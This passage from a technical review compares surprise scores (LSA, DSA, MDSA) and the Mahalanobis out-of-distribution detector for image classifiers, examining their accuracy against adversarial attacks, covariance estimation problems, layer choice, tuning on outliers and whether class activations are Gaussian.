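| BIM-A | 78.89 | 98.91 | 81.81 | 54.22 | 70.88 | 54.47 |
| BIM-B | 85.43 | 96.37 | 93.48 | 99.63 | 65.61 | 99.30 |
| JSMA | 95.74 | 98.69 | 95.41 | 63.90 | 82.74 | 63.26 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 68.88 | 96.77 | 85.85 | 50.26 | 79.88 | 48.91 |

On CIFAR-10, MDSA detected BIM-B images almost perfectly, at 99.30%, but did no better than chance on Carlini–Wagner images, at 48.91%. This may be because BIM-B keeps altering the image after the network misclassifies it, which can drive the activations far outside their usual range. The Carlini–Wagner attack changes the image as little as it can, so the activations may end up between two classes without being far from either. MDSA measures only the distance to the predicted class. DSA, which also considers the distance to other classes, reached 79.88% on the Carlini–Wagner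 images.

DSA had a higher AUROC than MDSA in 13 of the 19 combinations of dataset and attack, but MDSA did better on all four attacks against CIFAR-100, by 0.4 to 4.6 percentage points. MDSA's AUROC was higher than LSA's in seven combinations, lower in 11 and tied in one, and most of the differences were small. Replacing LSA with MDSA therefore saves time with little loss in detection. Replacing DSA with MDSA can save much more time, but it usually makes detection worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

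### Nearly constant neurons

A score should be stable as well as fast, so that a small change in the set-up doesn't give a very different result. MDSA can be unstable when a neuron has almost the same activation for every training image. If the neuron's standard deviation is 0.001 and a new image shifts its activation by 0.01, MDSA counts this as ten standard deviations, even if the shift has no effect on the network's prediction. If the standard deviation is exactly zero, the calculation divides by zero.

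This can also happen when every neuron varies. If two neurons always have equal activations, the difference between them is always zero, so the cloud of traces has no width in that direction. A covariance matrix with such a direction is called singular and has no inverse.

LSA has the same weakness, because the usual software uses the covariance of the training traces to shape its density estimate. Weiss and Tonella report that this software is likely to crash when traces have many neurons. They prevented most crashes by keeping only the neurons with the highest variance and adding a small number to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. In the rare cases where the calculation still failed, their program returned a score of 0, which contains no information about the input.

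Kim and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, dropping every neuron whose variance is below a threshold. On MNIST, a threshold of 0.001 removed 58 of the 128 neurons and raised MDSA's AUROC against all five attacks, including from 82.64% to 86.06% for FGSM and from 85.85% to 90.07% for Carlini–Wagner. On CIFAR-10, the same threshold removed 57 neurons and raised the AUROC for FGSM from 65.28% to 72.49%, but lowered it for BIM-A from 54.47% to 46.32%.

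No single threshold suits every network, because activations differ in scale. A threshold of 0.01 removed all 128 neurons on CIFAR-10, left four on MNIST and removed only one on SVHN. A threshold also doesn't help when two neurons vary a lot but always together.

The logistic regression may explain one result that makes LSA look much more fragile than MDSA. On MNIST, removing the eight neurons with the lowest variance lowered the AUROC of LSA for Carlini–Wagner images from 68.88% to 33.64%, while that of MDSA rose only from 85.85% to 86.24%. Because the regression uses a single score, it can only keep the order of the images or reverse it. If the 1% sample led it to reverse the order, an AUROC of 66.36% would become 33.64%. A value of 66.36% would fit well with the neighbouring results, such as the 64.45% after removing 17 neurons. Kim and colleagues do not suggest this explanation, and they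 read low values of this kind as a sign that the adversarial images really are less surprising than the normal ones.

### How many traces does a covariance matrix need?

A tester can save time by using only a random sample of the training data. To test whether this changes the results, Kim and colleagues ranked the test images using a sample and again using all the training data. The table gives the rank correlation between the two rankings, averaged over 20 random samples that each contained 10% of the data.

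| Network | LSA | DSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | failed | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Dave-2 | 0.92 | – | 0.99 |
| Chauffeur | 0.97 | – | 1.00 |

Except on CIFAR-100, MDSA was the most stable of the three. It relies on an average over many traces, which changes little when some of them are missing, whereas DSA depends on two individual neighbours that a 10% sample will usually not contain. On CIFAR-100, the correlation for MDSA was 0.64, which contradicts a note to the original table that the correlation exceeds 0.80 in all cases. LSA gave no valid result on that dataset.

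The likely cause, which Kim and colleagues do not discuss, is that each class has too few traces. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, so a 10% sample contains about 50 images per class, and each trace has 64 neurons. Fifty points can spread out in at most 49 directions around their mean, just as three points always lie in a plane. The estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 15 of the 64 directions, which makes the covariance matrix singular. Software may still return a score, for instance because rounding errors turn the zeros into tiny numbers, but that score depends heavily on the errors.

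The other results fit this explanation:

| Network and sample | Traces per class | Neurons | Traces per neuron | Rank correlation of MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 50 | 64 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 150 | 64 | 2.3 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 250 | 64 | 3.9 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 500 | 128 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| MNIST, 10% | 500 | 128 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| SVHN, 10% | 730 | 128 | 5.7 | 0.99 |

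At 3.9 traces per neuron, scores on CIFAR-100 are as stable as those on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Stability also drops on ImageNet when less data is used. With 10% of the ImageNet data, or about 130 images per class, the correlation for MDSA was 0.75 and the density estimate for LSA failed. With 30%, the correlation for MDSA was 0.96.

Even when the inverse exists, it can be inaccurate. Suppose the traces are Gaussian with a true variance of 1 in every direction. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, the variances estimated from n traces of d neurons will range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For 150 traces and 64 neurons, this is from 0.12 to 2.73. MDSA divides by these estimates, so a step in one direction may add more than 20 times as much to the squared distance as an equal step in another, although the true variance is the same in both. With the 500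 traces per class in the full CIFAR-100 training set, the range is still 0.41 to 1.84, so the full-data ranking used as the standard of comparison is also somewhat noisy.

Statisticians often deal with this problem by shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λsI

Here s is the average variance of the neurons, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the mixing. If two directions have estimated variances of 2 and 0, then s is 1, and a λ of 0.1 changes the variances to 1.9 and 0.1. The matrix now has an inverse, and a step of length 1 in the second direction gives a distance of 3.2, which is high but finite. The small number that Weiss and Tonella add to the diagonal for LSA works in much the same way.

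Another remedy is a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the variances above zero and uses zero as the inverse of each zero variance. In the example, the inverted values are 0.5 and 0, so a step in the second direction adds nothing to the distance. This prevents a crash, but it can hide the inputs that a tester wants to find. If an image's activations differ from the training mean only in a zero-variance direction, its score is zero, although no training image varied in that direction. Shrinkage would give the same image a high score.

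A tester can also avoid the shortage of traces by estimating one covariance matrix from all classes together, as Lee and colleagues' detector does. For CIFAR-100, a 10% sample would then provide 5,000 traces, instead of 50 per class, to estimate the covariance of the 64 neurons.

Sampling saves MDSA much more time on ImageNet than on MNIST, but it is also less safe there. Using 10% of the data reduced the run time from 7.76 to 5.59 seconds on MNIST and from more than four hours to 27 minutes on ImageNet, where the ranking changed considerably.

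A change in the ranking does not always harm detection, because inputs can change places within the normal group, or within the abnormal one, without affecting how well the score separates the two. Weiss and colleagues found that using a third of the training data lowered DSA's AUROC on adversarial MNIST images by less than 1%. They also tried sampling the least surprising traces first or leaving out near-duplicates, but neither method did better on corrupted images than random sampling, which is also the simplest and fastest.

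### The choice of layer

Researchers often calculate surprise scores from the last hidden layer because they assume it contains the most useful information. Kim and colleagues tested this on four image classifiers by calculating each score for every layer and measuring how well it detected adversarial images. They used three scores and four or five attacks per classifier, and the deepest layer gave the best result in only 17 of the 57 cases.

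This count covers all three scores together, so it does not show that MDSA depends less on the layer than LSA or DSA. The best layer also changed with the attack, so a layer that works well against one attack may work poorly against another. A tester who has examples of the abnormal inputs can try several layers and keep the best one, but a monitor for a deployed network has to catch inputs that nobody has collected yet.

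### Retraining the same network

Retraining a network changes its activations even if the data stay the same, because the starting weights are random. Weiss and colleagues trained 100 networks with the same design on MNIST to see how much this affects LSA and DSA. For abnormal inputs, they used adversarial images made with FGSM and images with realistic corruptions, such as changes in contrast.

For adversarial images, the AUROC of LSA averaged 92.4% but ranged from 88.2% to 96.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. DSA averaged 97.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.8. For corrupted images, LSA ranged from 75.8% to 79.5% and DSA from 82.8% to 84.2%. DSA was both more accurate and more stable in this test. Weiss and colleagues recommend averaging LSA over several independently trained networks. They caution that the difference in stability may not hold for other datasets.

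Some of the variation in LSA depends on the bandwidth, which sets the width of the bumps in the density estimate. Weiss and colleagues found that results varied much more between networks with some bandwidths than with others, though the standard rules for choosing a bandwidth worked well. MDSA has no bandwidth, so it avoids this source of variation, but its covariance matrix still changes with the network.

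Weiss and colleagues did not test MDSA and left that comparison to later work. A year later, Weiss and Tonella calculated MDSA on their 100 networks per dataset, but their main table gives only the averages. They released the full results, so other researchers could calculate the spread across networks, but only for how well MDSA finds misclassified inputs, not for how well it detects abnormal ones.

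The nearest equivalent comes from OOD detection, where *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports five training runs of a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC for OOD inputs averaged 93.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 percentage points and a range from 92.1% to 94.5%. The classifier's accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. These figures resemble those for DSA, but they do not show that MDSA is equally stable. The detector includes an additional trained component, there were only five runs, and each run's AUROC is an average over several tests, which evens out some of the variation.

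Other work suggests that a network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on it. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compares five independently trained ImageNet networks and finds that they classify normal images about equally well but differ greatly in OOD detection. In text classification, *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) shows that Mahalanobis scores differ between versions of the same network saved at different points in training. It criticises earlier studies for choosing the best detector using a single trained network.

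The length of training can matter more than the random start. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) follows a network for genomic data during training. After 50,000 steps, the network classified 82.20% of the test data correctly, and the Mahalanobis distance detected OOD inputs with an AUROC of 66.19%. After 500,000 steps, accuracy had risen to 85.71%, but the AUROC had fallen to 53.10%, close to chance. Choosing between the two versions by accuracy alone would therefore have selected the one that was worse at detecting OOD inputs.

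## How does the Mahalanobis detector for out-of-distribution inputs work?

Lee and colleagues published their detector in 2018, two years before software testers introduced MDSA. It works on a trained classifier without changing it. In its basic form, it calculates the average activation trace of each class in the training data and scores a new input by the Mahalanobis distance from the input's trace to the nearest average. Two additions, a small adjustment to the input image and a weighted sum of the scores from several layers, account for much of the accuracy that Lee and colleagues reported.

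They tested the detector on two common image classifier designs, a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, which they trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The OOD images came from other datasets, including TinyImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and LSUN (photographs of ten kinds of scene).

### From Gaussian classes to a softmax classifier

Most neural classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. The score for class c is

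z_c = w_cᵀa + b_c,

where a is the activation trace of the last hidden layer, and the weights w_c and the bias b_c are numbers that the network learns in training. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Lee and colleagues start from an older type of classifier, Gaussian discriminant analysis. It describes the traces of each class by a Gaussian distribution and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each class is for a given trace. They also assume a tied covariance, which means that every class has its own mean μ_c but all classes share one covariance matrix Σ. The clouds then have the same shape and size and differ only in position. The density of class c at the trace a is

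p(a | c) = K exp( −½ (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c) ),

where K is the same for all classes because it depends only on Σ and the number of neurons. Bayes' rule multiplies this density by π_c, the share of the data that belongs to class c, and divides the product by the total over all classes. The logarithm of the product, with the brackets multiplied out, is

log π_c + log K − ½ aᵀΣ⁻¹a + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹a − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

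Neither log K nor the quadratic term ½ aᵀΣ⁻¹a depends on the class. They change every product by the same factor, so they cancel in the division. The remaining terms have exactly the form of a softmax score, with

w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = log π_c − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

If each class had its own covariance matrix, the quadratic terms would differ and not cancel. The boundary between two classes is therefore straight with a shared covariance and generally curved without one, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto.

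Suppose the last hidden layer has a single neuron, and two equally common classes have mean activations of 2 and 6 and a shared variance of 1. The weights are then 2 and 6 and the biases −2 and −18, omitting log π_c, which is the same for both classes. At an activation of 5, the scores are 8 and 12, and the softmax function gives the second class a probability of 98.2%. At an activation of 20, the scores are 38 and 102, and the probability is practically 100%. Yet 20 is 14 standard deviations from the second class's mean, so hardly any input from that class would produce it.

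Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid this weakness of softmax confidence. The probability shows which class fits better, even when neither fits. The quadratic term, which would show how far out the trace lies, cancels in the softmax but remains in the Mahalanobis distance.

### Why the argument does not work in reverse

The derivation shows that Gaussian classes lead to a softmax classifier. The detector relies on the converse, that a softmax classifier's traces are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues say only that the traces "might" follow such a distribution, and their derivation doesn't support a stronger claim.

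Lecture notes from Stanford contain a counterexample, the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of phone calls in an hour. If the average count is m, the probability of the count x is e^(−m) m^x / x!. For two equally common classes with average counts of 2 and 6, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

x log 3 − 4.

The factor x! cancels, as the quadratic term did, leaving a linear function of x. A softmax classifier therefore gives exactly the right probabilities even though neither class is Gaussian.

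Clouds of many different shapes lead to the same softmax weights. Multiplying every class's density by the same function of the trace changes the shape of every cloud, but the function cancels in Bayes' rule. Rescaling the new densities so that each adds up to 1 affects only the biases. Slides from Georgia Tech describe logistic regression, the two-class version of softmax, as valid for a larger class of distributions than the Gaussian model.

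The appendix by Lee and colleagues shows how to construct a Gaussian classifier with the same decision boundaries as a trained softmax classifier, by setting each class mean to Σw_c, where Σ is the covariance matrix and w_c is the softmax weight vector for class c. This works for any softmax weights and any invertible covariance matrix, so the existence of a matching Gaussian classifier is no evidence about the real traces. Its means need not be close to the real class averages.

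Lee and colleagues also offered experimental support. They ignored the softmax layer and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean, measured by Mahalanobis distance. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) derive this rule in their lecture notes from the Gaussian model with shared covariance. If the classes are not equally common, the rule picks the class that minimizes half the squared distance minus log π_c. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

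| Network | Data | Softmax | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | 93.61 | 94.13 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | 78.08 | 77.86 |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | CIFAR-10 | 95.16 | 94.76 |
| DenseNet, 100 layers | CIFAR-100 | 77.64 | 74.01 |
| ResNet, 101 layers | ImageNet | 75.66 | 73.49 |
| ResNet, 18 layers | ImageNet | 68.69 | 63.32 |

The simple rule does almost as well as softmax on CIFAR-10 and loses two to five points on ImageNet, so the class means are evidently well separated. But the rule classifies an input correctly whenever the right mean is the nearest, which can happen with classes of almost any shape. Its accuracy therefore doesn't measure how quickly the data thin out around each mean, which a detector depends on.

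### The means, the tied covariance and the score

The detector estimates each class mean as the average trace of the training inputs with that label. For the tied covariance, it subtracts from each trace the mean of its own class and pools the results:

Σ = (1/N) × the sum over all N training inputs of (a_i − μ_{y_i})(a_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ

Here a_i is the trace of training input i and y_i is its label. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1 and 3 for two images of one class, and 5 and 7 for two images of another. The class means are 2 and 6, and each activation is 1 away from its class mean, so the tied variance is 1. The variance around the overall mean of 4 is 5, because it also includes the difference between the class means.

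CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class over the 512 neurons in the ResNet's last hidden layer, so the detector must pool the classes into one tied matrix. According to *Igeood* (2022), even the tied matrix often has no inverse in practice, and the detector then uses a pseudo-inverse.

The score of an input x with trace a is

M(x) = max_c −(a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c).

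The score is the negative of the squared distance to the nearest class mean, so a high score means the input looks normal, the reverse of a surprise score. In the one-neuron example, an activation of 5 has squared distances of 9 and 1 to the two means, so its score is −1. An activation of 20 has squared distances of 324 and 196, so its score is −196.

The tied covariance also makes distances to different classes comparable. Suppose instead the standard deviation is 1 in one class and 10 in another, and a trace lies one standard deviation from each mean. Its Mahalanobis distance to each class is 1, but the second class's density at that point is a tenth of the first's, because the same probability is spread over a wider range. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) therefore argues that a detector with separate covariances should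 use the full log-likelihood, which also accounts for how widely each class is spread, instead of the distance alone.

A shared (tied) covariance matrix describes classes poorly if their spreads differ. For two equally large classes with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the tied variance is 5 and the tied standard deviation is about 2.24. The detector then accepts inputs near the compact class too readily and rejects inputs near the wide class too readily. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, call the tied covariance an implausible assumption for neural classifiers.

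The same two estimates let a user add a class without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues calculate the mean of the new class and mix its covariance into the tied matrix with a weight of 1/(C + 1), where C is the number of existing classes.

### Adjusting the input image

The first addition changes the image slightly before the detector calculates its final score. The detector finds the nearest class and calculates the gradient of the squared distance D², which gives, for each pixel value, how quickly D² rises when that value increases. It then shifts every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the direction that lowers D²:

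x̂ = x − ε sign(∇ₓD²)

Here ∇ₓD² is the gradient, and sign replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1. The FGSM attack changes pixels in the same way, but the detector does it to make the image look more normal.

Making every image look more normal helps only if D² falls more for normal images than for abnormal ones. For a small ε, D² falls by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose a normal image has a D² of 500 and an average absolute gradient of 20, and an abnormal image has a D² of 520 and an average of 5. With an ε of 0.001, the first D² falls by 61 and the second by 15, so the gap between them grows from 20 to 66.

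*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to ODIN, an earlier detector based on softmax probabilities. ODIN's developers had observed that the adjustment tends to raise the scores of normal images more than those of abnormal ones. The Mahalanobis formula doesn't guarantee this. All else equal, the gradient of a squared distance is larger for a more distant trace, so an abnormal image could gain more than a normal one. Lee and colleagues don't explain why the adjustment works for their score, but they measure its effect.

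Adjusting the image also makes the detector slower. The plain distance needs one run of the network, whereas the adjusted version has to calculate a gradient back through the network and then run it again on the adjusted image.

### Combining several layers

The second addition uses earlier layers as well as the last hidden one. When Lee and colleagues scored each part of a DenseNet separately, the early layers often separated LSUN and TinyImageNet images from CIFAR-10 better than the final features did. Early layers detect edges and colours, which may differ between image collections even when the network doesn't use the difference in its final decision.

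Traces from early layers can be very long, because a convolutional layer produces a whole grid of values for each feature it detects. The detector averages each grid to a single number. A layer with 128 features on a 16 by 16 grid thus gives a trace of 128 numbers instead of 32,768. Each layer has its own class means and tied covariance, and the detector also repeats the search for the nearest class and the input adjustment for each layer. The final score is a weighted sum,

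α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α_L M_L,

where M₁ to M_L are the scores of the L layers. Lee and colleagues learn the weights α by training a logistic regression to tell normal from abnormal examples. A layer that doesn't help should get a weight near zero.

The link to softmax applies only to the last hidden layer, whose trace goes directly into the softmax scores. Earlier layers lack even this partial justification for assuming a Gaussian model.

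### How much each part adds

Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN images as outliers. They compared their detector with the softmax baseline and ODIN. The softmax baseline uses the highest class probability as its score. ODIN improves on this by dividing the class scores by a constant of up to 1,000 before the softmax step and by adjusting the input. The table shows their 2018 results in per cent.

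| Detector | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 32.47 | 89.88 |
| ODIN | 86.55 | 96.65 |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 54.51 | 93.92 |
| with input adjustment | 92.26 | 98.30 |
| with several layers | 91.45 | 98.37 |
| with both | 96.42 | 99.14 |

The plain distance rejected 54.51% of the SVHN images, far more than the softmax baseline but far fewer than ODIN. Either addition alone raised the rate above 91%. Using both added only about four or five points more, so the two additions largely catch the same images.

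ODIN also adjusts its input, so the fairest comparison is with the single-layer Mahalanobis score with this adjustment, where the difference is 5.7 points. Much of the detector's strength in this test therefore came from a technique that ODIN already used. These figures come from a single pair of datasets, and the differences are much smaller when measured by AUROC than by TNR.

Lee and colleagues also tested the same detector on adversarial images. On the ResNet for CIFAR-10, it detected Carlini–Wagner images with an AUROC of 95.84%, compared with 82.23% for local intrinsic dimensionality, a rival score based on how quickly the distances to an input's nearest neighbours grow. In the study by Kim and colleagues, MDSA did no better than chance against the same type of attack on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different networks and attack settings. MDSA also used only one layer, while Lee and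 colleagues combined several, with weights learned from examples of the attack.

When they learned the weights from the simpler FGSM images instead, the AUROC for Carlini–Wagner images was still 93.90%. For DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest image with a different label, the AUROC fell from 91.57% to 78.06%.

They also tried to fool the detector directly by generating images with a small Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. The images looked like random noise, and the network assigned them to that class. The detector still separated them from real CIFAR-10 images better than competing detectors did. But a single attack designed by the detector's own developers is a limited test. Carlini and Wagner had found that attackers could bypass several earlier detectors relatively easily, as Kamoi and Kobayashi point out.

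### What tuning on outliers contributes

The full detector needs a value for ε and a weight for each layer. Lee and colleagues chose both using 1,000 normal images and 1,000 outliers from the same collection as the test outliers. To detect SVHN images, for example, they tuned the detector on other SVHN images. Someone who deploys a network usually has no sample of the outliers it will receive.

Lee and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the tests, tuning on FGSM images instead of real outliers. The table gives the ResNet's TNR, in per cent, at 95% TPR. The softmax baseline needs no tuning.

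| Training data | Outliers | Softmax baseline | ODIN, real outliers | ODIN, FGSM | Mahalanobis, real outliers | Mahalanobis, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 | 40.3 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 44.7 | 72.5 | 69.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 20.4 | 49.2 | 33.5 | 90.9 | 70.3 |
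| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 31.6 | 90.9 | 56.6 |

With CIFAR-100 as training data and SVHN as outliers, the share of outliers detected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, so the detector missed about seven times as many. The drop was small for CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet or LSUN as outliers. The rate usually fell less for the DenseNet than for the ResNet.

Lee and colleagues claim that they can tune the detector without outliers "while maintaining its performance", which doesn't fit the CIFAR-100 results for the ResNet. They also say that their detector, tuned on FGSM images, beats ODIN even when ODIN is tuned on real outliers. It does in 15 of the 18 combinations of network, training data and outliers, and the three exceptions all have SVHN as outliers. When both detectors were tuned the same way, theirs always rejected more outliers than ODIN.

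Tuning on real outliers can also work poorly if they differ from the outliers in the test. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the Mahalanobis detector for the CIFAR-100 ResNet on SVHN and tested it on LSUN. The AUROC was 43.4%, worse than chance, compared with 98.2% after tuning on LSUN itself. A logistic regression can give a layer a negative weight, so that a large distance in that layer counts as evidence that the input is in-distribution. If such a weight suited SVHN but not LSUN, it could explain an AUROC below 50%.

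Tuning on TinyImageNet, by contrast, gave an AUROC of 98.4% on LSUN. Lee and colleagues had shrunk the images in both datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, which may have left similar artifacts that the early layers respond to. If so, tuning on one dataset and testing on the other could make the detector look more general than it is.

Hsu and colleagues object to tuning on outliers because no sample can cover the full range of possible outliers, so the choice of sample biases the detector. In their comparisons, they add up the layer scores with equal weights. This removes the need for outliers but favours layers with more neurons, because the average squared distance of the training traces to their class means equals the number of neurons in the layer. A layer with 512 neurons therefore contributes about eight times as much to the sum as one with 64.

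Hsu and colleagues choose ε using only normal images. They try six values and keep the one that raises the total score of these images the most, arguing that a large rise for normal images should be enough to separate them from outliers. They report that this method maintained or improved performance for several scores, including the Mahalanobis score.

Other researchers dropped the combination of layers. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves it out because combining layers requires explicit outlier data, and *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses only the last hidden layer. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines the Mahalanobis score as the distance to the nearest class mean with a shared covariance, without input adjustment or layer weights, and *MahaVar* (2026) still describes the detector in much the same way. In the 2018 comparison of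 parts, the result that matches this definition is the plain distance's 54.51%, not the full detector's 96.42%.

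## Are activations within a class Gaussian, and does it matter?

The Mahalanobis detector assumes that each class's activation traces follow a multivariate normal distribution, with the same covariance for all classes. The link with the softmax classifier does not prove this, so researchers have to examine the traces directly.

### What the assumption predicts

If the activations within a class are Gaussian, their squared Mahalanobis distances from the class mean follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of neurons. To see why, rotate the axes to remove the correlations between neurons, then divide by the standard deviation along each new axis. A trace's deviation from the class mean becomes d independent standard normal numbers, and the squared distance is the sum of their squares. The distribution has a mean of d and a variance of 2d, so with 128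 neurons the squared distances should average 128 with a standard deviation of 16, and 5% of them should exceed about 155.

To check whether activations within a class are Gaussian, a tester can take ordinary inputs that were not used to estimate the mean and covariance, calculate each one's squared Mahalanobis distance to its class mean, and compare the distances with the chi-squared distribution. The spread of the distances and the share of large values are more informative than the average, which over the training data equals the number of neurons whatever the shape of the distribution.

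Checking neurons one at a time can miss a serious departure from normality. Suppose half of the images have a variance of 0.5 in every direction and the other half a variance of 1.5. Each neuron looks almost normal, with 5.8% of its values more than 1.96 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 5% for a normal distribution. But the squared distances over 128 neurons cluster around 64 and 192, and about 47% of them exceed 155. The departure is small in each neuron, but all the neurons share it, so it adds up in the distance.

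### Normality, shared covariance and single clusters

The assumption combines three claims: the traces of each class are normally distributed, each class forms a single cluster, and all classes share one covariance matrix. A class with two clusters is not normal, and a class with one cluster may also fail to be normal because it has heavy tails (more extreme values than a normal distribution produces). Even if every class is normal, their covariances can differ.

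In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the claims about normality and covariance on the last hidden layer of ImageNet networks. They wanted to explain why the detector works well on some networks and poorly on others that are just as accurate. SwinV2-B classifies 87.1% of ImageNet test images correctly, but its Mahalanobis detector has a false positive rate of 58.2% on NINCO, a set of OOD images. (All false positive rates here are at 95% TPR.) The rate is only 31.3% for a ViT-B16 with 84.5% accuracy. Its developers trained this ViT with "augreg", a carefully chosen combination of image augmentation and regularisation.

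One test uses the length of a trace, its straight-line distance from the origin. If a class is Gaussian, the squared length averages the sum of the neurons' variances plus the squared length of the class mean, and it should vary little in a layer with many neurons. For 1,024 independent neurons with mean 0 and variance 1, lengths average 32 with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Correlated neurons allow more variation, so Müller and Hein drew artificial traces from the fitted Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of the real traces. In SwinV2-B, the real lengths varied much more than the artificial ones, both between and within classes, and had heavy tails. In the ViT, the lengths behaved roughly as a Gaussian model predicts.

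They also subtracted the class mean from each trace and compared the results with a normal distribution along three directions. SwinV2-B and another network, DeiT3, had heavy tails, while the ViT was close to normal. This comparison pools all classes, and pooling normal classes with different variances also produces heavy tails, so it can't show whether the individual classes are heavy-tailed. The variation in length within classes is better evidence against normality, although the simulation again gave every class the same covariance.

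To test the shared covariance, Müller and Hein measured how much the variance of each class differs from the shared variance. With Σ_c as the covariance of class c and Σ as the tied covariance, they calculated

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_c − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

and averaged (uᵀAu)² over all directions u. The result is the average squared relative difference in variance. A class whose variance is 50% too large in every direction would score 0.25. Averaged over the classes, the score was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for the ViT, which corresponds to typical differences of about 50% in the first two networks and 22% in the third. Sampling error cannot explain this. With about 1,300 images per class, it would add only about 0.0015 to the score if the traces were normal.

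Kamoi and Kobayashi give a reason to expect unequal covariances. A class's softmax score depends mainly on the product of its weight vector and the trace, and doubling the length of the trace doubles this product for every class. The highest-scoring class therefore depends mostly on the trace's direction, so the traces of a class can spread outwards from the origin like a spoke of a wheel. When they trained a digit classifier with only two neurons in its last hidden layer, the classes formed such spokes. A tied covariance gives every class an ellipse with the same orientation, so it cannot fit ten spokes that point in different directions.

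The evidence on whether each class forms a single cluster is weaker. Kim and Yoo saw several clusters per class in a language network, but projecting traces onto a plane can hide clusters or create false ones. The tests of length and variance don't settle this either, because two clusters can have the same typical length. A more direct test would fit one Gaussian and then several to each class, and compare how well they predict new traces.

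### Why directions with little variance dominate

A Gaussian cloud has the shape of an ellipsoid, and its axes are called principal directions. Along these axes the squared Mahalanobis distance is a simple sum:

D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d

Here y_i is the distance between the trace and the mean along direction i, and λ_i is the variance of the data in that direction. The directions are usually ordered from largest variance to smallest.

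Over the training data, y_i² averages λ_i, so each direction contributes 1 to the average squared distance, even if the data barely vary along it. Kamoi and Kobayashi studied a ResNet for CIFAR-10 with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, where the first nine directions contain about 70% of the variance. The other 503 directions contribute 503 of the 512 in the average squared distance, or 98%.

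Dividing by the variance also makes the distance very sensitive to unusual inputs in these directions, as it does with nearly constant neurons. A shift of 1 along a direction with a variance of 4 adds 0.25 to the squared distance, but the same shift along a direction with a variance of 0.01 adds 100.

### Does the detector use what the classifier has learned?

Kamoi and Kobayashi argue that Lee and colleagues' detector succeeds because OOD inputs stand out in directions that the classifier hardly uses. Lee and colleagues derived the detector from a classifier, which suggests instead that it measures how well an input fits one of the classes.

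They first trained a linear classifier on different sets of principal directions in the ResNet's traces. Its accuracy was 94.1% both with all 512 directions and with the first nine alone. With directions 10 to 512 it was only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. They then measured how well different parts of the distance separate SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images, and also tested a "marginal" distance that ignores the classes. The marginal distance uses the mean and covariance of all training traces together, which is the same calculation as plain MDSA. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, without input adjustment or additional layers.

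| Directions | Distance to nearest class mean | Marginal distance |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92 | 93.92 |
| 1 to 9 | 88.09 | – |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05 | 93.94 |

Removing the nine directions with the most variance did no harm. Euclidean distance, in which those directions have the most influence, reached 89.33%.

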